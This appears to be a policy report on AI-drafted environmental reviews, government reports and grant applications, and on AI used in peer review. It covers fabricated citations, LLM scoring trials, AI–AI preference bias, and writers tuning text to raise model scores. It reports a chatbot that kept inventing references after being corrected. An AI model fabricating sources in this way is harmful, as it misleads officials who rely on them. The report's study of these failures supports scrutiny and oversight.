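If the editors found as many problems as the writers in fewer hours, supporters would have a strong case for using AI on that kind of section. If the editors missed more problems, AI drafting would be saving time partly by skipping some of the analysis. A good result for the third group would suggest that AI is more useful for checking a draft than for writing it.

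To test how accurately a review predicts a project's effects, which planted problems cannot do, agencies would have to record how each section was drafted and compare its predictions with stream flows or fish counts after construction. They would also have to assign sections to AI at random, because staff would otherwise tend to use it for the easy ones. Results for a dam or a mine could take a decade.

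## Case reports of faulty documents that reached officials

Most evidence on how real officials handle faulty AI-drafted documents comes from cases that someone happened to expose. The accounts from environmental review are worrying but vague, and the best-documented cases involve other kinds of public decisions.

### Accounts from environmental review

In *Beyond the hype*, a talk to the US National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP), Schramm (2026) warned that agencies already receive AI-written reports with fabricated citations, wrong references to regulations and generic text that could describe any site. As an example of generic text, she showed a paragraph saying that wetlands are important to the environment because they are important to the environment. Schramm works for an environmental consulting firm, so she is well placed to hear about such reports, but consultants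 also have a commercial reason to warn people about cheap AI substitutes.

*Phantom science* (Parsons, 2026), a post on an ocean science blog, describes a similar case. Parsons looked up references in a government report that supported a major project. The references looked complete and most of the links worked, but they led to real papers on unrelated subjects. The invented studies all supported the developers' case that the project would do no environmental damage. When Parsons asked Google's AI for the missing papers, it gave him similar references that did not exist either, and it continued to do so after he pointed out the mistake. An official who checked references by asking an AI could easily be falsely reassured.

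Neither Schramm nor Parsons names a document, and no named US filing appears to have publicly confirmed their accounts. This is only weak evidence against those accounts, because an official who finds a fake citation in a company's draft can send it back for correction, and neither side gains from publicity.

One case in Ireland concerns a report by the planning board's own inspector. The Journal reports that the national planning board, An Bord Pleanála, approved an expansion of the Aughinish alumina refinery after finding that it would not significantly harm the environment. The board's minutes from the previous October record a concern that parts of the inspector's report "may have been written following interaction with an external ...", identified later in the minutes as ChatGPT. Two environmental groups have challenged the approval in court, one of them reportedly in part because of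 this concern. The minutes do not establish that the inspector used ChatGPT or that the report was wrong.

According to the Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, councils in England are also getting more and more AI-written comments from the public on planning applications, some of which are very long and cite invented policies or court cases. Officials then have to check the comments as well as the application. US agencies may soon have the same problem, because the December 2026 law gives opponents a reason to comment on every issue they might later want to raise in court.

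### Faulty assessments before language models

Officials approved faulty documents long before ChatGPT. Critics of environmental review in India have alleged that an assessment for a bauxite mine there copied one for a mine in Russia. In Ireland, a developer's housing application included the developer's own ecological report from February 2020, according to The Ditch. The planning board approved the development, but a court challenge stopped it, and the judge criticised the board for "laxity in scrutiny".

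A hollow or copied chapter therefore doesn't prove that someone used AI, but AI makes such chapters harder to recognise. Text copied from a Russian assessment may mention the wrong trees, and a reviewer who searches for a sentence may find the original. A language model can write new sentences for each site with the correct place names.

### The Tromsø school report

In February 2025 the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing eight schools because it needed to cut costs by several hundred million kroner. Municipal staff had written the proposal and a review of the evidence to support it. Parents and school employees could question the plan at nine public meetings, and many complained that its facts were weak and its analysis thin.

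*Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026) describes how the local newspaper iTromsø investigated the report. It is an entry for a journalism prize, so it presents the newspaper's work favourably, but an official evaluation confirms the main facts.

The reporters had noticed repetition, smooth consultant-style language and a lack of local analysis. Then teacher educators at the local university looked for the research the report cited and found that several of the studies did not exist. iTromsø searched library and research databases and telephoned the researchers named in the report, who said references and quotations attributed to them were false. On March 27, it published the story, 37 days after the municipality released the report.

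A commercial AI detector estimated that AI had generated 9 of the report's 18 references. Such detectors are unreliable, but if the estimate is right, an official who looked up three references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake.

The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. Its education director and chief executive lost their jobs. The municipality hired the consulting firm PwC to investigate. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) found that the project had no system for checking quality. Staff checked their own work, and managers read the document too superficially to notice errors. The municipality had guidelines that required staff to label their use of AI, but it had not made them widely known or trained anyone.

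PwC also concluded that the invented sources had not affected the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. But that general preference did not determine which eight schools to close, and PwC found that the proposal did not explain how the council's principles were weighed. If the result was fixed in advance, the review of the evidence may have had little influence, whoever wrote it.

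The municipality refused to release its staff's conversations with ChatGPT, but the county governor ruled that Norway's freedom of information law covers chat logs, and iTromsø received several hundred pages. According to Giske and colleagues, the logs show that ChatGPT produced much of the report and that the project leader told it not to check the quality of the text and sources.

Chat logs are much better evidence than a detector's estimate because they show what a writer asked for and what the model supplied. The detector iTromsø built could show only that passages resembled AI text, but the logs confirmed that ChatGPT had written many of them. Freedom of information laws mostly cover documents held by public bodies, however, so reporters would have a much harder time getting the same records from a private developer or its consultant.

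iTromsø used AI in its investigation too. It connected a language model to thousands of pages of school records and had the system point to the passages behind each answer, so that reporters could check them. The newspaper used this tool to calculate the cost per pupil at each school, and says that the municipality then put those figures in its own report.

More than a year later, in April 2026, the municipality advertised for someone to provide a new evidence base, according to Tromsø kommune's tender notice *Knowledge basis nursery and school structure Tromsø municipality* (2026).

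### Commissioned advice and official policies

The table compares the Tromsø case with three others in which governments published documents with invented sources. None of the documents was an application, but a public body relied on each of them or planned to.

| Document | Who wrote it | Role | Who found the invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-closure report, Tromsø, 2025 | Municipal staff | Government's own proposal | University staff |
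| Welfare compliance review, Australia, 2025 | Deloitte | Commissioned advice | A legal researcher |
| Health workforce plan, Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | Deloitte | Commissioned advice | Reporters |
| Policy on phones in schools, Alaska, 2024 | A state education official | Government's own policy | Reporters |

Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte to review its automated system for penalising jobseekers who break welfare payment rules. The review cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a judge. The quotation was especially serious because the department has to run the system lawfully, and a judge's words can be evidence of what the law requires. The Deep Dive's *Deloitte to Refund Australia for AI-Generated Errors in Government Report* reports that Deloitte agreed to give up the final payment on its A$440,000 contract.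 A corrected version of the review disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador commissioned a plan from Deloitte to deal with a shortage of doctors and nurses. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the plan attached real researchers' names to several fake studies. A familiar name makes a fake reference more convincing to someone who knows the field, but it also lets a reporter check with the researcher. Deloitte said that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations. Deloitte corrected and reissued the report, and the province introduced AI disclosure terms for companies bidding for its contracts, according to Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*.

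An Alaskan policy on school phones cited nonexistent studies because an education official had relied on AI. Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024) reports that the education department changed its references after repeated questions from another news outlet, the Alaska Beacon. The titles of the invented studies suggested research on adolescents, which is scarce. A psychologist explained that such research is difficult because schools have to give permission.

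Bhattacharya reports that the South African government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, 17 days after publication, because the draft cited fake research. The responsible minister said the most likely explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified.

These cases are only a rough guide to what happens with applications. Officials might catch more errors in applications because they know the applicant wants approval. An agency that receives an impact statement from a pipeline company must evaluate it independently, while a government that commissions advice may trust the consultant to have checked it. But a consultant risks its payment and future government work if it is caught, as Deloitte was in Australia, while a favourable error may win an applicant a permit worth far more.

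### What a court can do about a faulty impact statement

Opponents who find an invented source in a US impact statement can raise it in court, but to win they have to persuade a judge that the agency acted unreasonably.

The Supreme Court made this harder in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had rejected the impact statement, partly because it did not adequately analyse the additional drilling and refining the railway could bring. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court held that agencies have substantial discretion over which impacts to include.

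The Court also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much detail to provide. A judge should not cancel an approval over an inadequate statement unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to reject the project.

Suppose an impact statement cites four studies to show that a dam will not harm a fish run, and one of them is fake. The agency can argue that the error made no difference because the other three support the same conclusion. PwC reasoned similarly when it found that the fake sources in Tromsø had not affected the proposal. The agency's position is much weaker if all four studies are fake, because it has no evidence for its conclusion, and even a deferential judge does not have to accept a conclusion without evidence.

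Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, argues that AI-drafted statements may be especially vulnerable in court if agencies cannot trace the reasoning behind them. Since 2023, NEPA has required reliable data and professional integrity, so opponents can cite that requirement when a statement relies on a source that does not exist. Saren proposes that judges test the technical reliability of AI output much as they test expert evidence.

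She also suggests that courts may look at AI-drafted statements more closely because the Supreme Court ended its general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws in 2024. This seems doubtful for most drafting errors. That decision was about what laws mean, but a dispute over a bird survey is about facts and professional judgement, on which courts should defer to agencies under *Seven County*.

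Courts still find fault with environmental reviews. Two weeks after *Seven County*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on the Willow oil project in Alaska in *Ctr. for Biological Diversity v. Bureau of Land Mgmt* (2025). The government had based its review on full development of the oil field, then chose an option that fell short of that standard without giving a reasoned explanation. The court found this unlawful, but it upheld the emissions analysis and let the approval stand while the agency fixed the problem.

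In March 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled against the Forest Service over a logging and burning project. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Anderson* (2026), the agency had decided that the project needed no further analysis because the area had no grizzly bears, which was apparently wrong.

AI drafting can produce both kinds of error, though neither dispute was about AI. Opponents could point to a contradiction in the agency's reasoning in one case and to evidence of bears in the other. A bland chapter with no contradictions and no mention of a particular animal is much harder to challenge.

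Agencies have won all 18 NEPA cases that reached the Supreme Court, according to NAEP, but they do lose in lower courts. NAEP counted 15 cases for 2025 about environmental assessments, the shorter kind of review, and agencies won 9 of them. These figures do not measure how good the documents were, because opponents choose which ones to challenge and judges decide only the issues those opponents raise.

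Courts can't correct an error that nobody finds, so the agency's own checking matters most. Suppose 100 impact statements each contain an invented survey. Agency staff catch 50, and people commenting on the drafts catch 10 more. The other 40 go through, and the December 2026 law then rules out a NEPA lawsuit over the error. If commenters caught twice as many, 30 would go through. If staff caught 80 and commenters still caught a fifth of the rest, only 16 would go through.

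Schramm thinks AI will also help opponents, because a model can search an agency's entire record for contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The new law makes such a search most useful during the comment period. An agency could run the same search before it publishes the draft, when it can still fix errors without delaying the project.

### Why some failures become public

Case reports show that checks can fail, but not how often. Nobody knows how many AI-drafted documents officials handled without a problem, or how many fake references they caught before publication. The reports also overrepresent documents that many people have a reason to read. Hundreds of families may look for mistakes in a plan to close eight schools, while hardly anyone outside an agency may read an assessment for a remote gravel pit.

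Funders usually keep grant applications confidential, which may be why all the cases here come from documents that governments published. Fabricated citations have been found in published research papers, and they have probably appeared in some proposals too.

Some kinds of error are much easier to expose than others. In Tromsø, people complained at public meetings about thin analysis, but the consultation continued until the newspaper showed that some of the sources did not exist. Anyone can check whether a cited study exists, and nobody can defend a nonexistent one as a matter of opinion. It takes judgement to show that a report has too little on how a longer journey would affect a six-year-old, and officials can always reply that they considered the question.

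This makes the number of known cases a poor measure of change over time. It could rise simply because more reporters have learned to look up references. It could also fall as models that search the web cite more real studies, even if the analysis gets no better. Checking that the cited studies exist exposed the Alaskan policy, but it would not catch a real study of adult phone users cited as evidence about children.

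Public databases of AI incidents don't solve these problems, because they mostly rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1009* credits residents with discovering the fake sources in Tromsø, whereas Giske and colleagues credit university staff. The OECD's *AI-Generated Errors in Deloitte's Canadian Healthcare Report Spark Scrutiny* (2025) includes an explanation, labelled as AI-generated, of why the Newfoundland case counts as an incident.

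An agency could measure the rate of fake references by looking up every source in a random sample of impact statements. If it checked 300 and found no fakes, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all its statements contained one. It should also check some from before 2022, because people have always made mistakes in references. Measuring shallow analysis would take far more work, because specialists would have to read the underlying studies, visit some of the sites and judge what each statement had missed, preferably without knowing whether AI had helped to write it.

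## When reviewers use AI as well

Reviewers have access to the same language models as applicants, and Wilsdon expects them to assess proposals with the same kinds of AI agents that applicants use to write them, according to RoRI. Since a model can read an application in seconds, AI might restore some of the reviewing capacity that funders and conferences have lost. That depends on how well models judge submissions and on how applicants write once they expect a model to read their work.

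### How well models score grant applications

The largest test on recent grant applications comes from Britain. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications from 2023, submitted to two calls at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two at the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). UKRI, which oversees both councils, also shared the scores outside reviewers and panel members had given.

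Because the applications are confidential, the team had to run the models inside a secure system that UKRI had cut off from the internet. This limited the team to fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B. It scored each application ten times, with slightly different instructions each time, and the team averaged the scores.

The team then compared rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if two judges put the applications in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Gemma matched the reviewers' rankings somewhat less well than one extra reviewer would have. When the team compared it with one reviewer at a time, the correlation was 0.19, while the correlation between any two reviewers was 0.24. Gemma's correlation with the average reviewer score was higher, at 0.26, because averaging partly cancels out the reviewers' individual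 quirks, but a typical human reviewer would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of three others.

| Call | Applications | Gemma and a reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and a panel member | Two panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
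| Average | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma did much worse when compared with panel members, who agreed with each other far more than reviewers did. The comparison is partly unfair, because panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which gives them a common starting point. Gemma had only part of the application. UKRI provided the sections on the project's vision and approach, but not the separate sections on the team, the costs or the ethics.

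Larger and newer models would probably do better, but reviewers disagree so much that no judge could match them closely. If each reviewer's score combines a shared view of quality with that reviewer's own errors, a judge who knew the shared view exactly would still have a correlation of only about 0.49 with any one reviewer (the square root of 0.24). Gemma's correlation of 0.19 is well below that limit, but how to close the gap is unclear, since two models in the study that reason step by step before answering did worse than Gemma.

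An earlier test gave similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), models scored Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's correlation with the experts' average was 0.24 when it read the full text and 0.33 when it read only the title and summary. A judge who weighed the details of the methods should have done better with the full text. But the sample had only 142 applications, so the difference may be due to chance.

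None of these figures show whether the reviewer or the model was right. Reviewers can be biased, rushed or working outside their field, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have made the better choice.

### Rejecting the weakest and choosing the best

Thelwall and colleagues also calculate that someone using Gemma's scores to pick the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' average score 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

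Triage rejects some applications before full review, and its risk depends heavily on how many it rejects. Suppose a call receives 100 applications, scores follow a bell curve, and the reviewers' average is the correct answer. If the funder rejected the 10 applications that Gemma scored lowest, it would lose about one of the best 20, compared with 2 if it rejected 10 at random. If it rejected the lowest 50, it would lose about 7 of the best 20, compared with 10 at random. One human reviewer choosing the 50 alone would lose about 6, which is a good reason not to let one person reject half the applications either.

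The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to make a small initial cut of grant proposals, which people then check. *AI-Assisted Prescreening of Biomedical Research Proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, López-Verdeguer and colleagues, 2024), written by the foundation's staff, describes a pilot in which an algorithm looks for immature proposals and suggests to a human overseer which ones to remove. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, three algorithms trained on past applications flagged 122 of 714 proposals in one round as having little chance of success. Two human reviewers put 46 of those back, and the foundation rejected the other 76.

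The people therefore reinstated 46 proposals, more than a third of those the algorithms had flagged. The screening saved specialist reviewers only a modest amount of work, since they still received 638 proposals, 89% of the total. Only 34 of these won funding. At that rate, two or three of the reinstated proposals would have won, and probably fewer because the algorithms had marked them as weak. The human check added little work and protected a few applicants from a serious mistake.

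By the time a panel makes final decisions, most of the weak applications have gone, and the panel has to choose among good ones. Thelwall and colleagues consider their correlations too weak to justify replacing experts with AI at this stage. They see more promise in using AI for triage, to replace one of several initial reviewers, or to give second opinions that might reveal bias. They also suggest that a funder might accept AI decisions for very small or emergency grants, or in place of a lottery. The Innovation Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), a review of evidence for UKRI, supports AI for sorting and pre-screening applications but not for peer review or funding decisions.

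Correlations also don't show that a bias in one model affects more applications than the same bias in one reviewer. A reviewer who dislikes qualitative research harms only the few applications she reads. If a model scores such research too low, every qualitative application in the call loses points, as do those at any other funder using the same model. Averaging ten scores from that model reduces random variation but not this bias.

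### The CRANE call

CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers, used AI to make a much larger cut in 2026. It had about £580,000 from an EPSRC grant to give out in awards of up to £50,000, enough for 11 awards of the maximum size. The call document, CRANE (2026), allowed applicants to use AI tools to write their proposals. It also said that CRANE might use such tools "in initial assessment of proposals", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and panel members would decide the final ranking.

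In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them. CRANE had given some warning by mentioning AI in the call document, but an applicant could easily have understood it to mean that a person would read each proposal too. For the rejected half, no reviewer could be held accountable and the panel had nothing to rank.

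Academics protested, and on October 5, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the review for all applications, including those that had passed. The concerns went beyond accuracy. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* page lists a story in which the funder defends its data security and another in which a former head of UKRI warns against relying on AI in funding decisions.

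No proposal could exceed 4,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read. Reading 100 proposals of that length once would take one person about 33 hours, less than a week's work. CRANE had planned to announce results by September 11 and have projects start between October and December, so doing the review twice has probably taken CRANE more time than the tool saved.

If CRANE's tool was about as accurate as Gemma, it rejected roughly a third of the best proposals. It may have been much more accurate, and CRANE can use the reassessment to check. If the new reviewers do not know which proposals the tool rejected, CRANE can compare their scores for the rejected half with their scores for the half that passed. A large overlap would mean that the tool rejected many proposals as good as those it passed.

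### Rules for reviewers and UKRI's own trial

Funders began to restrict reviewers' use of AI soon after ChatGPT's release. The Australian Research Council banned peer reviewers from using generative AI in July 2023 after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*.

UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows applicants more use of AI than it allows reviewers. Applicants may use AI for substantial tasks such as developing hypotheses or writing an abstract. UKRI expects them to disclose this, and they may not have AI generate a whole section without human involvement. Reviewers and panel members may use AI only to polish the language of their own comments. They must not enter any part of an application into an AI tool, ask one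 to summarise it, or speculate about whether the applicant used AI.

The main reason for treating reviewers more strictly is confidentiality. A reviewer who pastes an application into a commercial chatbot risks exposing someone else's unpublished ideas, whereas an applicant who does so risks exposing her own. A funder could avoid this problem by running a model on its own secure system, as Thelwall and colleagues did, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the model's assessments.

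As part of the reforms it announced for October 2026, UKRI plans a trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. It says that human judgement will remain central. In a separate project funded by UKRI's Metascience Unit, researchers are testing AI in four roles: screening out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising the human reviews, and scoring individual criteria such as originality (KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*).

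No applicant can lose a grant through a retrospective trial. But the trial can only show whether AI agrees with past panels, and those panels may have made mistakes. The applicants were also writing for human readers, so a model that does well on their applications could do worse in a live call where applicants know a model will score the text.

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to go further. According to Times Higher Education, they call bans on AI an "inadequate response" and propose that funders use the technology to compare applicants' publications, collaborations and careers and draw up a shortlist. Such a shortlist would be harder to manipulate with good prose, because a career is harder to improve than the writing in an application. But like any reliance on track records, it would favour past winners.

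### AI-written peer reviews

Many reviewers already use AI, with or without permission. The three best-known estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, four AI conferences, 2023–24 | Share of review text that a model wrote or substantially changed | 6.5–16.9% |
| Pangram Labs, reviews for ICLR 2026 | Share of reviews that a model wrote entirely | About 21% |
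| Frontiers, survey of about 1,600 researchers, 2025 | Share of researchers who have used AI when reviewing | Just over half |

The first estimate uses the word-frequency method that researchers later applied to grant abstracts. Liang and colleagues also found more AI text in reviews that arrived close to the deadline, which suggests that some reviewers turn to AI when they run out of time. Pangram sells AI-detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The figure from the publisher Frontiers is self-reported and includes people who used AI only to tidy their sentences. Computer scientists probably use AI more than most reviewers, so the conference figures may not apply to history or nursing.

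A reviewer who reads the paper, forms an opinion and asks a model to write it up has done the main part of the job. If she instead pastes the paper into a model and submits its answer, the editor has an AI review under a human name and will probably give it too much weight. The problem is worse when several reviewers do this. Editors usually take agreement between independent reviewers as a sign that the verdict is sound, but two reviewers who consulted the same model are not independent. Even different models tend to agree. In the Swedish test, the average correlation between the models' scores was 0.34, compared with 0.22 between the models and the experts.

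### Trials at two AI conferences

Two large conferences have tried using AI openly. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on the human reviews but did not review the papers itself. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report that it sent feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. The system looked for vague comments, apparent misreadings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting their reviews and could revise them or ignore the advice.

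About 27% of the reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version was which usually preferred the revised one. The feedback also led to longer discussions between authors and reviewers, but had no detectable effect on the acceptance rate. Because the organisers assigned feedback at random, this is strong evidence that AI can improve what reviewers write. The feedback did not save reviewers work, since those who took the advice had to revise their reviews.

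AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 edition by giving each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The conference had received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and had nearly tripled its reviewing committee to more than 28,000 people.

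The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. All the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

Authors and committee members answered 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review, and rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the biggest differences were in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch,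 and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have noticed.

These ratings may make the AI reviews look better than they were. Answering was voluntary, and only 575 responses came from authors rating an AI review. Authors also viewed the AI reviews more favorably than committee members did, perhaps partly because the human reviews came with scores that could get their papers rejected, while the AI reviews did not.

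The pilot did not reduce anyone's workload either. Human reviewers did as much work as before and had the AI review to read as well. If two reviewers per paper each spent ten minutes reading it, that would add about 7,700 hours. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. AAAI would save time only if it let AI replace a human reviewer, which it has not tested.

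### When models judge text that models wrote

If applicants and reviewers both use AI, a model may end up judging text that it or a similar model wrote. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) tested how this affects choices by giving models two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one by a person and one by a model, and asking them to choose. The models tended to choose the item with the AI description. The AI descriptions may have been clearer, but people who judged the same pairs had a weaker preference for them, which suggests that clarity was not the only reason for the models' choices. The human comparison group was small, and the test did not involve grant applications.

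Even a moderate preference for AI-drafted text could matter in triage. Suppose 50 applicants use AI drafting and 50 equally good ones do not, and the model's preference raises the first group's scores by half a standard deviation. If the funder keeps the top half, about 30 of the first group and 20 of the second will get through. Applicants would soon notice, and once all 100 used AI, the advantage would cancel out, but everyone would be writing in the style the model scores higher.

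The greater danger is that applicants go beyond adopting a style and revise their text until a model gives it a high score. They can run the same kind of model as often as they like, but they can't try 20 drafts on a human panel. Thelwall and colleagues' data suggest that small gains would be enough. On the six-point scale, the standard deviation was about 0.8 for the reviewers' average scores but only about 0.3 for Gemma's. A gain of 0.3 points would move an applicant from the middle of Gemma's ranking to ahead of about five in six applicants. Thelwall and colleagues warn that people may start writing their proposals for AI instead of for experts.

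Some tools are also easy to mislead deliberately, as Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reported.

Companies adapted their writing to machine readers well before ChatGPT. Cao and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied the reports that US companies file with the financial regulator. Investors' software downloads these reports and counts positive and negative words. In 2011, two finance researchers published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many such programs adopted it. Companies whose reports attracted more machine readers then cut back on the listed words, but not in the same way on words that only an older, general-purpose list treated as negative. They seem to have been writing for the software, since a human investor would have found both kinds of words discouraging.

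Avoiding a word like "impairment" doesn't make a company healthier, so the software's scores became less informative. The same could happen in environmental review. If agencies used a model to check whether an impact statement covered every required topic in enough depth, consultants would run a similar model first and add paragraphs until the statement passed, and the agency would learn little from the result.

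### Checking instead of judging

AI's work is easier to verify when it looks for specific errors than when it assigns a score. A program can check whether a cited study exists, whether the acreage in chapter 2 matches the acreage in chapter 7, or whether the totals in a budget add up. A reviewer can confirm each reported error by looking at the page or the source, but she has nothing to look up to confirm a score of 4.7.

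Checks of this kind also remain more useful when applicants adapt to them. An applicant who knows that the funder will look up every reference can run the same check beforehand and remove any fakes, so the funder receives a more accurate document. Revising a proposal to get a higher score from a scoring model, by contrast, may raise the score without improving the proposal.

The AAAI results fit this division of labour, since respondents valued the AI reviews most for finding technical errors and criticised them for giving too much weight to minor ones. Biswas and colleagues put deliberate errors into published papers and found that their system caught substantially more of them than a model simply asked for a review. A tool built around specific checks seems to work better than a model asked for a general opinion.

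False alarms are tolerable if they are quick to dismiss. If an impact statement has 300 references and each takes two minutes to look up, an official would need ten hours to check them all. If a program wrongly flagged 5% of them, she would spend half an hour on the false alarms. The program needs to search a library database, though, because a chatbot that answers without looking anything up may confirm studies that do not exist, as Parsons found.

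Checking whether a source supports the claim is harder. A model can compare a sentence with the cited study and point to the relevant passage, but it may misread that passage. AAAI respondents reported that the system had misread some equations and tables. An official could therefore treat each warning as a question that the applicant must answer with evidence. Impact statements are well suited to such checks because agencies publish them, so confidentiality is much less of an obstacle than it is with grants.

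Having a program run these checks would improve the quality of review more than its speed. Reviewers seldom make the checks now, so the program would save them little work and give them more errors to follow up. It would save time mainly if applicants had to run the checks and fix the errors before submitting.

Even better models will not be able to detect a consistent fabrication by checking the text alone. If a consultant invented a frog survey and kept its numbers consistent, the document would pass. To catch the fabrication, the agency would need evidence from outside the document, such as time-stamped photographs, the field biologist's original notes or a visit to the wetland.

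## What funders and regulators have changed, and the evidence for it

UKRI has announced the fullest package of changes so far, with eight measures published in September 2026 that it began applying in October. It wants to cut the median wait for a decision on applicant-led grants from 195 days to 90 by 2031, according to Times Higher Education. The table lists the measures and the main problem each could help with.

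| Measure | Main problem | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on applications to calls likely to attract many | Volume | Already in use, now expanding |
| Larger, longer awards for government priorities | Volume | New emphasis |
| More freedom for staff to choose how to assess each call | Varies by call | New |
| Interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards | Text that reveals less about the applicant | Some awards already have interviews |
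| Distributed peer review for suitable high-volume calls | Shortage of reviewers | Expanding after trials |
| First sorting by UKRI staff, including outright rejection | Volume | Test |
| Weighting the criteria to suit each call | Scores that do not match the call's aims | Trial |
| AI-assisted assessment | Reviewers' time | Trial on past applications |

The package doesn't ban AI drafting or introduce a new lottery. An interview might reveal that an applicant can't explain her own proposal, but none of the eight measures would routinely catch a false claim in a proposal.

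### Bans and disclosure

NIH adopted a stricter policy in a notice dated July 30, 2025. For applications due on or after September 25, 2025, it will not consider any that are "substantially developed by AI", or that contain sections substantially developed by AI, because it does not regard them as the applicant's original ideas. NIH said some investigators had used AI to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, and it also warned about plagiarism and fabricated citations.

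Applicants may still use AI for limited purposes, such as reducing paperwork. But the notice does not define "substantially", so a biologist who gives a model detailed notes and gets back a finished methods section cannot be sure whether the notice allows this.

If NIH detects AI drafting after it has made an award, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles research misconduct. It can also refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

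NIH says it uses the latest detection technology, but detectors are unreliable for individual texts. NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review in September 2026, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). If people had written nearly all of them and a detector wrongly flagged 1%, NIH would suspect about 350 applicants who had done nothing wrong.

Universities help enforce the rule by asking for a signature. The University of California, San Francisco requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section of the application, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The signature makes one person responsible, but someone willing to ignore the ban may also be willing to sign falsely. NIH applied the ban to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group to show whether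 it changed how people write.

UKRI asks applicants to disclose substantial use of AI instead of forbidding it. This avoids having to define how much use is too much, but applicants have a reason not to disclose if they think reviewers will mark them down. In astronomy, where most recent papers show signs of AI assistance, hardly any authors disclose it. Even honest disclosure would not help reviewers much if nearly all applicants reported using AI.

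Bans also raise a fairness problem. NIH's notice doesn't restrict a large university from paying professional staff to improve an application, or a company from hiring a consultant, but a small company or a researcher writing in her third language may have only a language model. Müller, who criticises AI's role in writing proposals, acknowledges that he used AI to write his critique and found it valuable as a non-native English speaker. NIH might accept that kind of help, but applicants who fear losing a grant may avoid it anyway.

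The case for a ban is stronger if the effort of writing used to keep out people with poor projects, because AI would then remove a useful barrier. But the evidence that it kept them out is thin. A ban is also an indirect way to stop someone from sending 40 applications, since a funder can limit the number each person submits.

### Limits on the number of applications

In the same notice, NIH limited each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, to six applications a year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH can enforce this limit by counting the applications each investigator submits.

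The limit affects few people, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 13 of whom send nine applications each while the rest send an average of 1.5. The limit would then cut the workload by 39 of about 1,600 applications, or 2.4%.

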